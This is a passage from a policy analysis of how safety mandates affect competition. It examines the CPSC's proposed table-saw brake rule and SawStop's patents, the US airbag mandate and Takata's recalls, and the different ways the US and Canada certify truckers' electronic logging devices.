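Buyers would have paid more at once. The CPSC expected retail prices to rise by as much as $285 to $700 for bench saws and $450 to $1,000 for larger types, with the cheapest bench saws more than doubling to $400 or more. It expected sales to fall by 17% to 50%, compared with 14% to 38% in its 2017 forecast. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group that supports the rule, puts the total cost to consumers at $30 million to $35 million a year in its *Table Saw Fact Sheet 2025* (2025), while the CPSC's lowest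 estimate was $208 million.

The strongest challenge to these figures is about which saws cause the injuries. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the rival makers' trade group, notes that an earlier CPSC survey attributed 10.5% of injuries to bench saws and 68.7% to cabinet saws. In 2023 the agency put those shares at 60.9% and 9.1%. If the older share for bench saws were right and nothing else changed, the injury cost per bench saw would drop from $3,503 to about $600, within the range of what the rule would cost. The case for cabinet saws would get stronger. The rule's value for bench saws, the cheap saws whose buyers would lose most from higher prices, therefore depends on a classification that the agency and the industry still dispute.

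The Power Tool Institute also cites an outside review that found a net loss of $388 million a year. The reviewer cut the estimate of injury costs by at least half, partly because newer blade guards were already preventing some injuries.

### Whether blade guards had already solved the problem

Since January 2010, UL's voluntary standard has required a modular blade guard, which comes off in pieces and goes back on more easily than older designs. The CPSC must by law rely on a voluntary standard if it adequately reduces the risk and most firms follow it, so the industry's legal case against the rule depended on these guards.

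One CPSC study supports the industry's position. Using 2017 injury data, staff found that the risk of injury was 7.19 times greater on saws that did not meet the newer standard. But emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no statistically significant trend over that period in either the total or the rate per saw.

The sevenfold difference in risk between saws that met the standard and saws that did not is hard to reconcile with the overall injury rate, which rose from 34.7 per 10,000 saws in 2010 to 38.1 in 2017. The study attributed 12.2% of injuries to saws that met the standard and 68.2% to saws that did not, with the rest unknown. Combined with the sevenfold difference, those shares imply that more than half the saws in use had the new guards by 2017, so injuries per saw should have dropped steeply. The CPSC suggested that careful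 people may have been more likely to buy the newer saws, which would make the guards look better than they are.

The industry group answers that old saws stay in workshops for decades, and that average yearly injuries fell by 9.3% between 2002–2006 and 2016–2021. That decline is modest and could have other causes. The study also found that the guard was off in 22 of the 25 accidents involving a modular guard and in 91 of the 102 involving an old one. Some cuts require removing the guard, and many users evidently leave it off. The CPSC had good grounds for concluding that the guards were not enough, but the evidence does not show that they are useless.

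One weakness in the evidence for the brake is that much of it comes from SawStop, which reported more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury. The Power Tool Institute used SawStop's data to argue that SawStop owners touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users, perhaps because they feel safe and remove the guard. The agency could not predict whether users would become careless, but it reasoned that an effective brake would still make their injuries less severe.

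### Why the licensing talks failed

Gass offered licences for several years and nobody took one. The Power Tool Institute says he wanted 8% of the retail value of every saw with the technology, along with other onerous terms. Both accounts can be true, since manufacturers had little reason to pay 8% for a feature that no law required and few customers had asked for.

Once SawStop was making its own saws, it began refusing licences to other toolmakers. Stanley Black & Decker, a large toolmaker, told the CPSC that it, Bosch and Ryobi had all asked for licences in 2009 and that SawStop had turned them down for fear of losing sales. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) reprinted letters that Grizzly, a smaller maker of woodworking machines, had sent to the agency. Gass wrote to Grizzly in 2011 that a licence was now "far more challenging because of the risk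 it creates to SawStop's business", since any royalty would be less than SawStop could earn by selling the same saws itself. He said that if the CPSC acted, SawStop would offer non-discriminatory licences to everyone, and that if Grizzly was serious, it should encourage the agency to adopt a standard. Grizzly's chief executive asked again in 2023, and the head of SawStop replied that he saw no licensing agreement "in our near future".

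Grizzly chose which letters to submit, but the reasoning in them makes commercial sense. Without a mandate, each licensed rival would compete for the minority of buyers willing to pay extra for a brake. With one, every saw sold would need the technology, and SawStop could collect royalties from manufacturers whose customers would never have bought a SawStop. The offer also gave rivals a reason to support the rule, because that was their most likely way to get a licence.

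Gass repeated the promise to the California Senate committee in 2012, pledging to license more than 90 patents without discrimination and at a reasonable price. TTS Tooltechnic Systems, the German group that owns the tool brand Festool, bought SawStop from him and his partners in 2017. Two years later its chief executive told the CPSC that, with so much intellectual property involved, it was "no longer" simple to say what such a licence should include. Asked again during the last round of rulemaking, SawStop said only that it was considering whether to commit to one. The founder's promise gave little protection to companies that would have to redesign their products in reliance on it.

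### Three working methods and one seller

The CPSC answered the monopoly objection mainly by pointing to its performance standard. It argued that there were already three ways to pass the test and that a rule would encourage more. But of the three, only SawStop's was available on an ordinary saw in the United States.

In July 2015, SawStop took Bosch to the International Trade Commission (ITC), which can block imports that infringe American patents. A judge ruled against Bosch in September 2016. Bosch said the process was far from over, Fine Homebuilding's *Bosch Responds to SawStop Lawsuit* (2016) reported, but in January 2017 the full commission banned it from importing and selling its REAXX saw. According to the CPSC, the ban rested on two patents, while the Power Tool Institute counts six. The CPSC first proposed its rule less than four months after the ban. By the 2023 proposal, the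 two patents had expired, but Bosch still sold no such saw in the United States.

In May 2024, SawStop sued the Austrian manufacturer Felder, claiming that its Preventive Contact System infringed three patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Table Saw Maker Says Austrian Rival Infringes 'Safety System' IP* (2024). Felder's system senses a hand before contact and moves the blade with magnets, so it differs from SawStop's in both detection and response. Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG* reports that the companies settled within eleven weeks and that the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars SawStop from bringing the same claims again. No court decided whether Felder's design infringes, so other manufacturers learned only that an original design might still get them sued.

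Several of the big makers also jointly developed a system that they describe as faster than SawStop's and cheaper to reset. They never sold it because they expected a patent suit that would cost each side $7 million to $10 million.

Some of SawStop's patents also seem to cover results. The Power Tool Institute says that some cover any system that reacts quickly enough after contact, whatever the mechanism, and that some run into the 2030s. If courts upheld such claims, a performance standard would not help rivals avoid the patents, because a saw that passed the test would probably infringe. This may be why SawStop's founders could ask for a performance standard. Yandle expected a firm with a patented technology to oppose such a standard, but he was thinking of a patent on a particular device.

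At a hearing in February 2024, SawStop's chief executive, Matt Howard, offered to give up the company's "840" patent (number 9,724,840) if the CPSC adopted the rule. He told the commissioners, "We are not a gatekeeper." Two of them disagreed in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024), issued a week after SawStop sued Felder. They noted that SawStop held more than 100 patents and that the suit involved three it had told the agency not to worry about. Howard had called the question of licensing SawStop's other patents "moot".

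In April 2024 supporters of a House bill on the subject also objected to the timing of the offer, because SawStop would release the patent only when the rule took effect. Until then rivals could be sued for starting research and development, so SawStop might be the only legal seller when the mandate began, with competitors years behind. The bill did not become law, but the objection was sound. The CPSC had set a period of 36 months, instead of the normal maximum of 180 days, so that other suppliers could develop systems and arrange licences. If the patent had stayed in force until the rule took effect, those suppliers would have lost much of the 36 months.

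President Trump's Executive Order 14267, of April 2025, required the chairman of the FTC to list federal regulations that restrict competition. That September the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent the White House budget office recommendations on more than 125 regulations and cited the table-saw proposal as one of a few examples. He wrote that "the sole patent holder of the finger detection technology" had proposed the rule to eliminate competition. His only source for this was an opinion column in *The Wall Street Journal*.

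Taken literally, Ferguson's description is wrong. SawStop's founders petitioned for a rule, but the CPSC wrote it and published it over their rivals' objections. SawStop also wasn't the only firm with the technology. Bosch and Felder had built working systems, and the German company Altendorf sells saws with overhead cameras that track the user's hands. But the CPSC wrote in 2023 that "a single supplier" dominated the technology. Felder's and Altendorf's systems are for large industrial saws, and Altendorf's reportedly adds more than $15,000 to the price. Anyone who wanted a portable saw with the technology had to buy SawStop's, which started at about $900, and that would probably have stayed true for years under the mandate.

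### What a licensing condition would have changed

Stanley Black & Decker, a SawStop rival, asked the CPSC to issue no rule until SawStop and its owner had committed to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and to seek no injunction against a company willing to pay. In response to a similar suggestion, that it provide an open licence, the agency said it had no authority to license patents or control prices. That answers a request for compulsory licensing, but withholding its own rule, as Stanley Black & Decker asked, takes much less power. The statute already required the CPSC to look for ways to limit harm to competition, and the agency had used the rule's effective date for that purpose. It might have made that date depend on a signed commitment.

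Such a condition would probably not have lowered prices much. The CPSC put the likely royalty at about 8% of a saw's wholesale price, or $32 on a $400 saw. Most of the predicted price increase of $285 to $700 came from redesign, stronger frames and extra parts. The agency treated royalties as transfers and left them out of its cost totals. Royalties would have mattered more on expensive saws. At 8%, a cabinet saw wholesaling for $2,000 would carry a royalty of $160, more than twice the cost of the added parts, which was about $58 to $74. This is why Stanley Black & Decker wanted the royalty based on the brake and not on the whole saw.

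A licensing commitment would have made more difference to which firms could stay in business, because nothing obliged SawStop to keep to 8% or to grant any licence. Before a mandate, a refusal kept Grizzly from selling saws with brakes, but it could still sell ordinary ones. Under a mandate, manufacturers, like the buyers in the worked example, could not have gone without the technology, so a refusal could have closed the American table-saw market to Grizzly. The CPSC counted 23 suppliers, seven of them small, and expected most of the small firms to license the technology, or to leave the market if they could not get acceptable terms.

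A licence would not have solved the problem of scale. Estimates of redesign and retooling costs ranged from $100,000 to $700,000 per model, and the industry estimated $2 million to $10 million per manufacturer. A small company with a fair licence could still find that its table saws, often a few percent of its revenue, were not worth redesigning. If it did redesign them, it would also have to pay royalties to a competitor.

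Even a patent licence might not have saved the rule. The CPSC's statement of August 2025 dropped several proposals at once, including rules on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, and the leadership's objections went well beyond patents. But Feldman, by then acting chairman, had himself made the patent argument the year before, and a binding promise to license the patents would have taken that argument away.

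Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5281* (2026) and its House version, *HF 4897* (2026), would ban the sale of any plug-in table saw that fails the 3.5 mm test, but exempt any company that cannot obtain a necessary patent licence on FRAND terms. The exemption removes the patent holder's reward for refusing to license. If SawStop refused Grizzly a licence, Grizzly could go on selling cheaper saws without a brake, and SawStop would lose both the royalty and the advantage of the mandate. The legislature would not have to set a royalty or decide which patents matter.

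A manufacturer that would rather not add a brake could also exploit the clause by making a low offer, letting the talks fail and claiming the exemption, which would leave its customers without protection. The bills name no agency to judge whether an offer was fair, so the courts would have to decide after someone sued the manufacturer for selling the saw.

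## Airbags: does a guaranteed market cut costs or concentrate supply?

Airbags show how a mandate affects prices and suppliers when no single patent holder controls the required technology the way SawStop controlled the saw brake. When Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, several large firms already made them, and the carmakers buying them were big enough to play suppliers off against each other.

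### From a choice of restraints to a required airbag

After the *State Farm* decision, the government had to consider a rule that only airbags could satisfy. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, considered and rejected one in July 1984. She doubted that airbags would be as cost-effective as automatic belts, feared that drivers would turn against an unfamiliar device, and thought that an airbags-only rule might stifle other inventions. Her rule required automatic protection in 10% of 1987-model cars and in all cars by the 1990 model year. Carmakers could use airbags, automatic belts or specially padded interiors, but each car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars.

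*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is a University of California, Davis, study for California's air regulator, which wanted lessons for greenhouse gas rules. Most carmakers at first chose automatic belts, which were cheaper. About 6 million cars of the 1990 model year had them, and 2.3 million had a driver's airbag. But drivers disliked the belts, and Chrysler advertised its airbags with testimonials from crash survivors. Airbags overtook automatic belts in the 1992 model year.

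A federal transportation act of December 1991 required airbags for both front seats in every car built from September 1997 and every light truck built from September 1998. The law now specifically required airbags, although they still had to protect dummies in a crash test.

Insurance companies lobbied for automatic protection throughout. Allstate advertised airbags in 1975, when hardly anyone could buy them, and in 1988 USAA offered policyholders $300 for choosing a car with one. Insurers pay for injuries and do not sell airbags, so they gained most if airbags were common and cheap, whoever made them. Their lobbying is therefore weaker evidence of regulatory capture than a patent holder's would be.

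### How far the cost fell

Abeles and colleagues asked airbag suppliers and two carmakers for cost data but got nothing authoritative, so they relied mainly on three studies in which contractors for NHTSA, the car safety regulator, took airbag systems apart and priced the pieces. The estimates include standard mark-ups that roughly double the manufacturing cost, so they reflect the price a car buyer would pay if the industry priced normally.

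| Driver's airbag system | Units a year | Estimated cost to the buyer (2002 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Tempo, 1987 | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Ford Tempo, 1987 | 350,000 | $390 |
| Ford Crown Victoria, 1992 | 300,000 | $251 |
| Ford Taurus, 2000 | 250,000 | $180 |

Making more of the same Tempo system cut its cost by two-thirds. The cost then halved again by 2000 at somewhat lower volumes, so something other than volume also lowered it. One cause was that later systems often used a single electronic chip costing a few dollars to sense crashes, while early ones mostly used three or four electromechanical sensors. Chips were getting cheaper anyway, so the mandate probably contributed more to the first fall than to the second.

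The study also fitted experience curves, which relate the cost of a unit to the number already made. The equation is

Y = A × X^b

where Y is the cost of a unit, X is the number of units, A is the cost of the first one and b sets how fast the cost falls. For a pair of front airbags, the middle curve has A = $10,051 and b = −0.1956. Each doubling of output then cuts the cost by about 13%, because 2 to the power −0.1956 is about 0.87. By this curve the 10,000th system costs about $1,660, the millionth $670 and the 3.5-millionth $530. Abeles and colleagues had few data points and offered the curves only as an illustration. Such a curve also credits output with everything that happened while output grew, including the cheaper sensors.

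Carmakers had predicted much higher costs, partly because the proposed rules allowed automatic belts, so a carmaker could assume that it would build few airbags and that each would be expensive. In 1982 Ford told congressional auditors that an airbag would cost buyers $1,476 in 2002 dollars if Ford made 200,000 a year, but $419 if nearly every car had one. Abeles and colleagues conclude that a rule for airbags alone would have lowered costs sooner, because nobody would have spent money on automatic belts. In 1984, though, Dole could not know that buyers would reject the belts. For greenhouse gases, though, they recommend the broadest possible performance rules, because carmakers have many ways to cut emissions.

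These estimates assume the mark-ups, so they don't prove that suppliers passed their savings on. Better evidence comes from the government's index of the prices that American airbag makers received, which fell about 8% in roughly the three years after December 1999. Every new car already had airbags by then, so growth in volume could explain little of the drop. Autoliv, the largest supplier, told investors in 2000 that its unit prices would keep declining because of carmakers' purchasing power.

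The mandate did not visibly hurt car sales either. The study tracked year-to-year changes in sales of individual models from 1989 to 2002. Sales rose by an average of 1,042 cars in the 195 cases where an airbag became standard, but fell by an average of 2,254 across all 1,523 cases. This is not good evidence that airbags increased sales, because sales of individual models swung by many thousands from year to year, and GM, for one, gave priority for airbags to new and redesigned models, which may have sold better anyway. But a fall on the scale that the CPSC predicted for table saws would probably have shown up. An airbag added a few percent to the price of a car, whereas the saw brake would have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws.

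### Whether the mandate narrowed the field

Industry estimates in the study give these shares of sales by value in 2000:

| | US airbags | World airbags | US seat belts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoliv (Sweden and US) | 33% | 35% | 12% |
| TRW (US) | 30% | 26% | 40% |
| Delphi (US) | 17% | 11% | 0% |
| Breed (US) | 6% | 4% | 25% |
| Takata (Japan) | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Others | 9% | 9% | 8% |

Three firms had 80% of the American airbag market, partly as a result of mergers. Several of these came just as the 1991 act took full effect. In 1997 Breed bought Allied Signal's seat belt and airbag business, and Autoliv combined with the airbag division of Morton, an American maker of inflators, which generate the gas. In 1998 TRW bought out Magna, its partner in a joint airbag venture.

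Autoliv's airbag sales grew from $164 million in 1993 to $3.2 billion in 2002, though much of the increase came from the Morton merger. Its profits do not look like a monopolist's. Net income in 2002 was $181 million, less than 6% of airbag sales and an even smaller share of total sales, which included seat belts.

Abeles and colleagues compared airbags with safety devices that no law required. Carmakers put anti-lock brakes on luxury cars in the 1980s, and GM made them standard on most of its cars in the 1990s. Installation leveled off below 70% for the Detroit carmakers and stood at about half for Japanese ones, though experts had expected almost universal adoption. GM then removed anti-lock brakes and side airbags from the standard equipment of most 2003 models, which saved it about $220 a car. The mandate increased demand for front airbags and prevented carmakers from dropping them in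 a bad year. The number of suppliers still shrank, although supporters of mandates argue that larger and steadier demand should leave room for more.

The study has no supplier shares for anti-lock brakes, so it cannot show whether that market was less concentrated. Sales abroad allow a rough test because, according to the study, no comparable rules were in effect there. The United States accounted for 32 million of the 70 million airbags in the study's world total for 2000. If unit counts are a fair guide to value, the table implies that Autoliv, Takata and TRW together had a little over 80% of sales outside the United States, about the same as the top three had inside it. Autoliv was also growing in countries and products that the law did not cover, including side airbags. Its output rose from 20.5 million airbags in 1997 to 51 million in 2002, and much of that growth came after the American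 market for front airbags had filled up. However, the company had built its early scale on American demand.

Research costs explain the concentration better than factory costs do. Suppliers told Congress in 1979 that the cost of a driver's airbag module would fall 68% as output rose from 13,000 to 200,000 units, and 75% at 900,000. Most of the saving therefore came early, and cars of the 1998 model year carried roughly 18 million front airbags, enough for twenty factories making 900,000 each. Autoliv spent roughly $175 million to $200 million a year on research and development, or $4 to $5 for each of the 43.5 million airbags it sold in 2000. To match that spending, a firm that sold 2 million airbags would have had to recover $88 to $100 on each, when a complete module cost less than $50. The gap is large even though some of Autoliv's research went into belts and a small firm could have done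 less research.

Economies of scale could therefore have concentrated this market even without a mandate. The rule may still have made research more expensive by requiring airbags to do more.

### Why advanced airbags favored full-system suppliers

Early airbags inflated with enough force to kill. By 2003, according to Abeles and colleagues, airbags that inflated in low-severity crashes had reportedly killed 231 people since 1990, 142 of them children or infants. NHTSA responded by revising its crash protection standard, Standard 208, to require "advanced" airbags that accounted for the size and position of the person in the seat.

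The new requirements were still a performance standard. NHTSA thought carmakers could meet them in several ways, from folding the bag differently to adding sensors that detect how close a person is, at a cost of $20 to $127 a vehicle. In early 2002, however, the trade magazine WardsAuto reported that the rule gave "a decided advantage" to suppliers that understood the whole system. An airbag that must open gently or not at all for a small child depends on a seat sensor, a control unit and an inflator working together, and the belt affects how far the person moves before the bag opens. A firm that made only inflators, however good, could not show that the car would pass, so another company had to combine the parts and take responsibility for the result.

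Few firms could do this. The industry's trade council had nearly 40 members and listed five as systems suppliers: TRW, Delphi, Autoliv, Breed and Takata. An insider at a carmaker told WardsAuto that some suppliers had merged and others had backed out since the rule took shape, so carmakers had to go back to NHTSA for relief. Among other things, they asked to fit advanced airbags to 10% of their vehicles by September 2003 instead of 35%.

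Carmakers had their own reasons to want a lighter rule, so their complaint about suppliers is not neutral evidence. But the mechanism is plausible, and supporters of performance standards tend to overlook it. Specialists can compete under a standard for a single part, but a standard for how a whole system behaves favors firms that can supply all of it. Carmakers could combine the parts themselves, as some now do, but they would then need the expertise they had been paying suppliers for.

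### Takata and the price of an inflator

Takata had only 5% of the American airbag market in 2000, but by the middle of the next decade it was one of the three largest airbag makers in the world, partly because it sold a cheaper inflator. Its growth suggests that the large suppliers could not keep smaller rivals from growing.

In the late 1990s GM told Autoliv to match Takata's price or risk losing the business, according to *The quest to save a few dollars per air bag* (2016), a New York Times investigation reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. Linda Rink, an Autoliv scientist on the GM account, recalled that Takata's inflaters were as much as 30% cheaper per module, a saving of several dollars. Autoliv's chemists took one apart and found that its propellant was based on ammonium nitrate, a compound that heat and moisture can make unstable. When they fired a mock-up, it shattered the test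 fixture. The company's head chemist, Robert Taylor, said his team refused to use the compound.

These accounts come from former employees of a competitor, and GM declined to comment. Honda said that in the late 1990s nobody in the industry understood the risk. But a propellant expert at TRW, which also used ammonium nitrate for a few years, described the compound's "well-known issues" in a 2003 presentation. TRW freeze-dried it, added a pressure valve and welded the inflators airtight. These precautions were not cost-effective, and TRW had stopped using ammonium nitrate by the end of 2006.

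Takata had its own reasons for choosing ammonium nitrate. After explosions at its inflator plant in Washington State in 1997, it had to buy inflators from competitors. *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, adds that ammonium nitrate made inflators smaller and cheaper, with less toxic fumes. In some of these inflators, the propellant later burned too fast and burst the metal canister, spraying fragments at the car's occupants.

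The first recall, in November 2008, covered 3,940 Hondas in the United States. By August 2016 the total had reached 64 million airbags, and the defect had killed at least 14 people and injured more than 100.

The mandate did not require carmakers to buy from Takata, and they had safer suppliers to choose from. The required test measured how well a new car protected a dummy in a crash, and a propellant that deteriorated over years of heat and humidity could pass it. A consortium of carmakers wrote the inflator specifications. In 2004 it called for extra stability tests on ammonium nitrate, but nobody seems to have enforced them. Airbag makers did compete on price, partly by cutting a kind of quality that the regulator did not measure and car buyers could not see.

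The small number of suppliers mattered more once the recalls began. A trade newspaper was reporting an inflator shortage by November 2014. In June 2015, Senate staff found that Takata was making hundreds of thousands of replacement inflators a month. They also found that the replacements might not remove the risk, because Takata still could not identify the root cause. Even at 500,000 a month, Takata alone would have needed more than ten years to make 64 million. Fiat Chrysler refused to use Takata's inflators as driver's-side replacements, The New York Times reported in *Takata Chief Apologizes for Airbag Problems*. Other carmakers kept fitting ammonium nitrate airbags to recalled cars, and seven put them in some of their new 2016 models.

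Rivals could not easily fill the gap. Autoliv's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 says that the company can usually add production lines within a few months, but that adjusting capacity may take longer after a competitor's major recall. Autoliv made 61 million front airbags worldwide that year, fewer than the number of Takata airbags under recall in 2016. A market with many medium-sized suppliers might have had more spare capacity, and each defective design would probably have been in fewer cars.

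### Supply in 2025

Key Safety Systems acquired Takata in 2018, and the combined firm, Joyson Safety Systems, belongs to the Chinese company Ningbo Joyson. TRW's airbag business is now part of the German supplier ZF. The *Analysis Report* from MarkLines, an automotive data service, lists only three suppliers for the American and European airbag markets: Autoliv, Joyson and ZF.

Autoliv estimates that it had about 44% of the world market for airbags, seat belts and steering wheels in 2025, up from 27% in 1997. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the company as more than twice the size of its closest competitor, which would leave that competitor with less than 22%. Autoliv also estimates that its share of the airbag market was 35% in 2000 and 44% in 2025. The 2025 airbag figure includes steering wheels, so the two are not exactly comparable, but Autoliv's share has clearly grown.

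Prices do not seem to have risen with concentration. In high-income countries, carmakers now spend about $350 per vehicle on airbags, belts and the steering wheel together. The Tempo's driver airbag alone cost about $195 in 2002 dollars before mark-ups, even at high volume. The airbag case therefore supports the claim that prices can fall for decades while supply narrows to a few firms, but it does not show that concentration caused the fall.

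Carmakers' bargaining power probably kept prices down. Autoliv's ten largest customers provide about 70% of its sales. Its contracts usually run for the life of a car model, but they typically guarantee no minimum quantity, fixed price or exclusivity, and the carmaker may move the work to another supplier at set intervals or at any time. Carmakers are therefore not locked in to one vendor, though they have few other suppliers to choose from. Toyota and Hyundai buy much of their safety equipment from affiliated companies, and the Chinese carmaker BYD gets it from a subsidiary, which buys inflators from Autoliv.

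Having few suppliers also makes collusion easier. The European Commission investigated anti-competitive behavior among suppliers of occupant safety systems, even though those suppliers had strong customers. Autoliv resolved its part of the case in 2019.

Autoliv, the largest vendor, also helps write the rules that create demand for its products. Its annual report lists crash ratings and government regulation among the main reasons carmakers buy more safety equipment per car, and describes a partnership with CATARC, China's main automotive research and standards body, to help shape Chinese safety standards. Autoliv is also working on the rules for virtual crash tests, which replace some physical tests with simulations of the human body, and it sells the simulation software.

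## Electronic logs for truck drivers: who should decide which devices qualify?

Most long-distance truck drivers in the United States must log their working hours on an electronic device, which costs far less to develop than an airbag. By 2022 the federal list had more than 700 products, so patents and economies of scale don't seem to have kept many vendors out. Regulators still had to decide who should check that a device works. The United States lets vendors certify their own devices, while Canada requires an accredited outside body to test each one first.

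### What the rule required

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the 1930s. Today a driver may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, but many are paid by the mile, so they lose money whenever the truck is parked. Levinson notes in *‘Data Driven’ Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the limits from the start.

An electronic logging device (ELD) makes evasion harder because it records data directly from the truck. A small box plugs into the network that links the engine's computers and also records the truck's GPS position. A phone or tablet in the cab shows the log, and the vendor's software stores it. Each driver signs in to a personal account, and the device logs the time the truck is moving as that driver's driving time. Inspectors can check the log at the roadside.

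Congress mandated electronic logging devices in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, issued the rule in December 2015. Vendors could register devices from February 2016. Most trucking companies had to use them from December 18, 2017, but those with an older type of electronic recorder had two more years to switch. The rule exempts some short-haul work and trucks with engines made before 2000.

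### What the mandate did for vendors

Clem Driscoll, a market researcher, estimated in early 2019 that American revenue from truck-tracking systems and ELDs had doubled since 2015 to $1.1 billion, mostly because of the mandate. About 3 million units were in service, so revenue was roughly $370 per unit. Transport Topics' *With ELD Rollout in Rearview Mirror, Focus Turns to Fleet Management* reported the estimate and quoted a manager at Trimble, an established vendor, who spoke of a "huge influx of competitors" and pressure on prices, and said "there can't be that many suppliers."

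Established vendors such as Omnitracs, Trimble and Verizon Connect had sold tracking systems to large fleets for years. The newcomers' products needed only cheap hardware, online software and a phone that the driver often already owned, which suited small carriers. KeepTruckin, now called Motive, and BigRoad did well, while others such as One20 and ZED Connect dropped their products. Data on prices and market shares from those years are scarce. *Supporters of ELD Delay*, a packet from Rep. Babin's office that opponents of the mandate circulated in 2017, put the first-year cost of a phone-based ELD at $1,244 to $2,588. Those totals seem to include a thirteenth month of fees. Without it, the range is about $1,200 to $2,450, including a phone data plan.

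In the sole-vendor example, the mandate doubled the price of the device. Here, a guaranteed market attracted dozens of sellers and turned the basic product into a commodity. Large carriers also benefited. Many had installed ELDs years earlier, so the rule cost them little while raising their smaller rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman would have predicted. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which speaks for large carriers, defends the mandate. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) wants the government to repeal it or exempt small carriers with good safety records, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*.

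Vendors lobby too, but the public record shows little of what they ask for. A federal disclosure form, *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently filed for the truck-camera company Lytx, lists "electronic logging device registration" among the subjects its lobbyists raised with Congress in early 2026, but does not give the company's position. In Canada, a group of vendors working with the Canadian Trucking Alliance publicly defended outside testing when it was running late, in Driver's Choice's *Message from CTA Team Canada ELD Vendors*. The group said its members expected to pass, so they stood to gain if other vendors failed.

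### Self-certification in the United States

Before December 2025, an American vendor could register a device with FMCSA by declaring that it met the specifications and submitting the paperwork. The agency did not test or inspect the device. Wiseman (2025), in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*, credits this approach with the rapid market growth the agency wanted. But he also describes devices that failed to record changes in duty status, broke down when sending data to inspectors or allowed improper edits. Fleets usually discovered these faults after buying and installing the devices.

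Security was also poor. In 2017 the security firm IOActive examined three entry-level devices on the federal list and found that all could be compromised. Communications were not encrypted, for example. An ELD connects the truck's internal network to the internet, so an intruder might be able to send commands to the vehicle. The National Motor Freight Traffic Association (NMFTA), a trade group that studies truck cybersecurity, found that FMCSA's test plan had no security requirements for the device itself. The plan's section on quality assurance still read "Insert the Quality Assurance program here." A third-party certifier working only from that plan would have missed the weaknesses IOActive found.

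Fraud by vendors became the bigger scandal. On November 12, 2026, FMCSA removed 133 devices from its list, the most it had ever removed at once. It revoked 121, and the providers withdrew the other 12. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) describes allegations that some providers ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time while the truck was on the road. Others allegedly uploaded false logs during inspections, or produced logs in which trucks reached 130 miles an hour, so that long trips seemed to take less time.

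Such fraud is hard to spot from inside the cab. Jeremy Disbrow of the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of roadside inspectors, said that tampered devices "usually look perfect". Inspectors have to compare the log with other documents, such as a fuel receipt showing that a driver was in North Dakota on a day when the log places him in New Mexico. Some providers alter shipping papers to match the false log.

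### Third-party certification in Canada

A Canadian vendor chooses a certification body accredited by the transport minister and pays for the testing. After certification, the vendor must report every change to the device, and the certifier decides what to do about it. FPInnovations, the first accredited body, says on its website that it takes four to six weeks to test and certify a device.

The first Canadian certificate is dated July 23, 2021, the month after the mandate took effect, so carriers at first had no lawful device to buy. By late November, only eight devices from seven vendors were certified. FleetOwner's *Canada takes more systematic approach to ELD certification* reported that the three certifiers then working used different procedures. The authorities delayed strict enforcement, then delayed it again to January 2023. There were 22 certified devices in March 2022 and 55 that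 November.

Transport Canada's *List of electronic logging devices*, whose latest entry is from January 2026, includes 101 certified devices from about 40 vendors. ISAAC Instruments, a Canadian company, has 12 of them, and Samsara and Fleet Complete have eight each. These counts only hint at who leads the market, because they don't measure sales. Many established American vendors are on the list, including Motive, Omnitracs, Trimble, Verizon Connect and Samsara, so Canadian carriers seem to have lost access mainly to lesser-known brands.

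| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who establishes compliance | The vendor | An accredited certifier |
| Start of the mandate | December 2017 | June 2021, with strict enforcement set for January 2023 |
| Devices listed | More than 700 by 2022 | 101 in early 2026 |
| Devices removed | 133 in November 2026 alone | 16 in all, some for administrative reasons |

The gap in the number of devices overstates the gap in competition. Wilkens (2026) reports in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations* that NMFTA researchers think dozens of registered American devices may run on the same software platforms. A carrier that replaces a revoked device could get nearly the same product under another name. Canada's list also contains near-duplicates, since one vendor may need separate certificates for its Android and Apple versions.

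Testing costs seem to have kept some small suppliers out. *ELD suppliers face steep certification costs ahead of mandate* called these costs an "undeniable barrier" for some firms that served the American market. Wiseman also expects the Canadian system to raise prices by limiting choice, though he gives no figures. However, the Canadian Trucking Alliance's *List of Third Party Certified ELDs Continues to Grow* said in March 2022 that the first 15 certified vendors already covered an "overwhelming majority" of the Canadian market. The alliance had its own partner vendors to promote, but the claim is plausible because the big brands were among those certified.

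Certifiers can also fail. Within months of the Canadian mandate, a video claimed to show how to cheat a certified device, and the authorities investigated the body that had approved it. FreightWaves' *Canada ELD tester investigated as video claims device can be cheated* reported that the complaint came from Gary Dhaliwal, whose company had won the first Canadian certificate and competed with the device's maker. Dhaliwal had a commercial interest in the complaint, but certifiers also have one in approving devices, because vendors pay their fees and can switch to another certifier.

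In the summer of 2023 CSA Group, one of the three certifiers, stopped certifying devices. Its customers had to take their devices to the other two to be evaluated again, according to Park (2024), in *Is Your ELD on Transport Canada's 'No Longer Certified' List?*. Carriers were then surprised to find devices they were using on a list of products that had lost certification, though most of those devices had only changed certifiers. That also helps explain the 16 revoked entries, since two of them, from J. J. Keller, have the same identifiers as devices that are still certified.

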